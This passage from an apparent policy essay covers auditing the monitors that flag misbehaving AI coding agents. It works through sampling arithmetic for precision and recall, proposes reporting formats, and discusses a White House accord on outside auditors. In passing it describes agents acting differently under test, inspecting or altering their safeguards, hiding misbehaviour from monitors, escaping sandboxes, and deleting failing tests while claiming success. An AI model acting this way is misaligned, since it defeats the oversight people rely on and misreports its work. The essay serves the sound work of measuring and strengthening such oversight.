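AI agents may behave differently when they suspect a test, whereas fireworks sound the same whether or not a city has installed microphones. Agents may also be able to study the monitor. OpenAI's internal coding agents can inspect the documentation and code behind the company's safeguards, according to IT Brief UK, and in some cases could try to alter them. Training agents to avoid flags may reward misbehavior that the monitor misses as well as good behavior. The number of flags would then fall while the monitor's recall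 got worse. A measurement of recall may therefore be out of date as soon as the developer changes the agent or the monitor.

Finally, the check on an AI monitor often uses the same evidence as the monitor. A police search for casings is a weak test of a gunshot alert, but it doesn't depend on the sound. A reviewing model usually reads the same log as the monitor and may make the same mistakes, as Kohli's nine language models often did. A reviewer who examines the files the agent changed, or interviews the person who gave it the task, is less likely to repeat the monitor's mistakes.

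### An invented audit

Suppose an AI monitor scans 1,000,000 sessions in a month and flags 2,000. Reviewers uphold 300 flags, reject 1,500 and can't decide on 200. The monitor's precision is 15 percent if none of the undecided cases was misbehavior and 25 percent if all of them were.

Auditors then draw 3,000 of the 998,000 unflagged sessions at random, read them all and find no misbehavior. That sounds reassuring, but by the rule of three it is consistent with a miss in one unflagged session per thousand, or about 1,000 misses in all. The lowest plausible recall is therefore

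300 ÷ (300 + 1,000) = 23 percent

The 3,000 clean sessions are also consistent with a recall of 100 percent. They rule out only a monitor that misses more than about three-quarters of the misbehavior.

If employees had happened to report 20 misses that month, New York's formula would instead give a score of 2,000 ÷ 2,020, or 99 percent.

How many clean sessions would show that recall is at least 90 percent? The misses could be at most a ninth of the 300 upheld cases, or 33. That is about one in 30,000 unflagged sessions, and ruling out a higher rate takes about 3 × 30,000 = 90,000 clean sessions. The same reasoning gives the other rows:

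| Recall to establish | Misses allowed | Clean sessions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 50% | 300 | 10,000 |
| 75% | 100 | 30,000 |
| 90% | 33 | 90,000 |

Even a monitor with a true recall of 95 percent would often fail this test. It would miss about 16 sessions in the month, and a random sample of 90,000 would contain at least one of them about three times in four. The auditors would then need a larger sample to show that recall is at least 90 percent.

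The task is even harder when misbehavior is rare. If the reviewers had upheld 30 flags instead of 300, 90 percent recall would allow only about three misses. To rule out more than that, the auditors would have to read over half of the unflagged sessions.

All these numbers depend on the auditors labeling every session correctly. Suppose they can't decide on 3 of the 3,000 sessions. If all 3 were misbehavior, recall could be as low as 10 percent.

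Shared blind spots have a similar effect. Suppose the auditors use a language model to read the sample, and it recognizes only half of the cases that the monitor missed. A clean sample of 3,000 would then be consistent with up to about 2,000 misses, and recall could be as low as 13 percent. If the model can't recognize some kind of misbehavior at all, it would find no cases of it even after reading every session.

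False accusations are easier to deal with because people can reread the sessions the model marks. A model that wrongly marks one harmless session in a thousand would count about 90 harmless sessions as misses in a sample of 90,000, few enough for people to reread them all.

### Reading the most suspicious sessions

Most monitors give each session a suspicion score and flag those above a threshold. Auditors can read more of the unflagged sessions that scored just below it. Suppose the monitor in the example missed 200 cases, 160 of them among the 10,000 unflagged sessions with the highest scores and 40 among the other 988,000.

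A simple random sample of 3,000 would usually contain none of the 200. If the auditors instead read 1,500 sessions from the high-scoring group and 1,500 from the rest, they would expect to find about 24 misses in the high-scoring group. Each session they read in that group represents about 6.7 sessions, so they would estimate that the group contains 160 misses. Recall is therefore probably no more than about 65 percent (300 ÷ 460). The developer can also use the 24 misses they found to improve the monitor.

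However, this sample is worse at ruling out a very low recall. If reviewers found no misses among 1,500 of the low-scoring sessions, there could still be about 2,000 misses in that group, so recall could be as low as 12 percent. The simple sample gave a lower limit of 23 percent if it contained no misses.

To raise the lower limit on recall without reading more sessions, the auditors have to assume that the scores indicate where misses are more likely. If at least half of all misses are among the 10,000 highest-scoring sessions, a recall below 90 percent would put at least 17 misses there. A sample of about 1,800 sessions from that group, all clean, would rule out a recall that low, compared with 90,000 without the assumption.

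That saving is enormous, but it depends entirely on an assumption that is least likely to hold in the most worrying cases, because an agent that hides its misbehavior well would get a low score. Auditors can test the assumption by planting concealed misbehavior and checking the scores of the cases the monitor misses. They could also choose which sessions to review using a second monitor of a different kind, such as an activation probe if the first monitor reads text.

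Estimating the number of misses doesn't require this assumption, as long as the auditors weight their findings by each session's chance of selection.

### What a developer should publish

A single accuracy figure would hide most of these difficulties. A developer could instead publish the counts behind its figures, along with the range of error rates that they allow. For the invented audit, with a few more invented details, the report might look like this:

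| What to report | Invented audit |
|---|---|
| Sessions that agents ran | 1,100,000 |
| Sessions that the monitor read | 1,000,000 |
| Flags raised, and flags that reviewers opened | 2,000 and 2,000 |
| Reviewers' decisions | 300 upheld, 1,500 rejected, 200 undecided |
| Unflagged sessions checked | 3,000, drawn at random |
| Misbehavior found in them | none, with none undecided |
| Precision | 15 to 25% |
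| False positive rate, per harmless session | 0.15 to 0.17% |
| Recall in the sessions that the monitor read | 23 to 100% |
| Disagreement | a second reviewer reread 500 flags and disagreed on 60 |
| Who ruled | the developer's staff on flags, outside auditors on the sample |

The first two rows prevent a developer from counting unread sessions as clean. If misbehavior was as common in the 100,000 unread sessions as in the rest, the lower limit on recall across all sessions would be 21 percent, and it would be lower if agents in unusual setups misbehave more.

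When the undecided cases are reported separately, readers can calculate the lowest and highest precision by counting them all as wrong or all as correct. That range reflects only the uncertainty from the undecided flags. The 60 disagreements out of 500 suggest it could be too narrow, because a different reviewer might have rejected some of the 300 upheld flags or upheld some of the rejected ones.

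The last row matters because reviewers decide which flags are upheld. Readers should know if the same model raised and reviewed the flags. Mixing flagged and unflagged sessions helps keep auditors from judging a session more leniently just because the monitor didn't flag it.

Planted cases need separate totals, because adding them to real ones would make misbehavior look more common and the monitor look more successful. The report should also name the versions of the agent and monitor and give the definition of misbehavior that reviewers used.

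### Cost, privacy and secrecy

At ten minutes a session, reading 3,000 sessions takes 500 hours, which a large AI developer can easily manage. Reading 90,000 takes 15,000 hours, about a year of work for seven or eight people. Some sessions would take far longer than ten minutes, as METR found when it had AI models read the transcripts from the Hugging Face incident.

The number of clean sessions needed depends on how common the misbehavior is, so a company with ten times the traffic but the same rate of misbehavior needs no more. A developer could read 250 sessions a day and reach 90,000 in a year, provided that neither the agents nor the monitor changed much during that time. A language model could read the sessions first, with people checking everything it marks. The developer would also have to plant known cases of misbehavior to measure how much the model misses.

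Privacy is a more serious objection when the sessions belong to customers. People give AI agents medical records, unpublished work and company secrets, and few expect a stranger to read the log. Developers can begin with agents that their own staff use, as OpenAI did when it monitored coding agents. For customers' sessions, auditors could work on the developer's premises and read logs with names and other personal details removed, though removing these details may also remove evidence of what the agent did wrong.

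Asking for consent is fairer to customers, but the sample then represents only those who agree. If some customers refuse, or have contracts that prevent the developer from storing their sessions, the report should list those sessions as unaudited.

Developers may also worry that publishing error rates would help people or AI agents evade the monitor. The totals in the table seem unlikely to do so, because they don't reveal what the monitor looks for. A breakdown by type of misbehavior is riskier, because it would show where the monitor is weakest, and future models may learn from the published text. The developer could give the breakdown to its auditors and board and publish only the totals.

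A developer that honestly reports "23 to 100 percent" would also look worse than a rival that advertises 99 percent. Developers should therefore all use the same format. Mascellino reports that the six companies that signed a White House accord on AI safety in September 2026 agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. They could agree on a format at those meetings.

### Will outside auditors check the monitors?

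Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The companies promised four layers of control: internal controls that monitor their models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee.

The outside auditor's job includes checking monitors. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the third commitment, under which the auditor assesses whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended".

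The phrase "as intended" is a problem because the developer decides what the monitor is meant to do. If a company designs a monitor to read every session within 30 minutes and send suspicious ones to a queue, an auditor could confirm that it does so without learning how much misbehavior it misses. Edgeworth's audit of the gunshot company had a similar limit, since it checked the company's arithmetic but not its rulings.

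It is also unclear which misbehavior the audits will cover. The first commitment is to monitor models' capabilities and alignment "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", and to ensure that models don't hack or access systems in unintended ways. This plainly covers an agent that breaks out of its sandbox. It may not cover one that deletes a failing test and claims success, although the phrase "areas like" could be read to include that.

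The companies have since agreed on dates. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report from December 2026, cites a White House statement that each company will have an internal team and an outside auditor in place by the end of 2026 "to monitor model safety". This wording is looser than the accord's, since an auditor could satisfy it by testing the model without examining the developer's own monitor.

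By January 31, 2027, the companies are supposed to have minimum internal standards for their controls, and they will aim to have a board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They may start work a month before the standards exist. They could use that month to press for standards that include error rates, but if they write the standards themselves, they will later be judging their own work.

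Desai (2026) warns about this kind of conflict in *Schellman CEO*. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assessments, so she has a commercial interest in strict requirements for assessors. Her main criticism is still sound: the accord doesn't define who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the promise with audits of very different quality. She adds that if an audit leaves out major risks, customers may mistake its narrow findings for a general endorsement.

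Desai wants assessors to disclose their business relationships with the developer, explain their methods and be free to report bad news. She also mentions a new service from the AICPA, an accountants' organization, and AIUC, which certifies AI agents. The service combines a standard audit of a company's controls with technical tests of its agents, repeated every quarter. Regular retesting makes sense for monitors too, because their error rates can change with each new model.

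Under these suggestions, the developer would still choose and pay the auditor, so the auditor would lack the financial independence that IEEE 1012 generally calls for in the most critical software. The government could change that by law. The accord is voluntary for now, although its text includes the statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). President Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

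Auditing a monitor's error rates doesn't require anyone to "get into these models," which Trump told reporters is very hard because they are so complex. The auditors need a complete list of sessions, the right to choose a random sample from it themselves, the logs of those sessions, and permission to publish what they find. Four people starting in early January could read 3,000 sessions in a little over three weeks, in time for the board committees that aim to meet by the end of the month.
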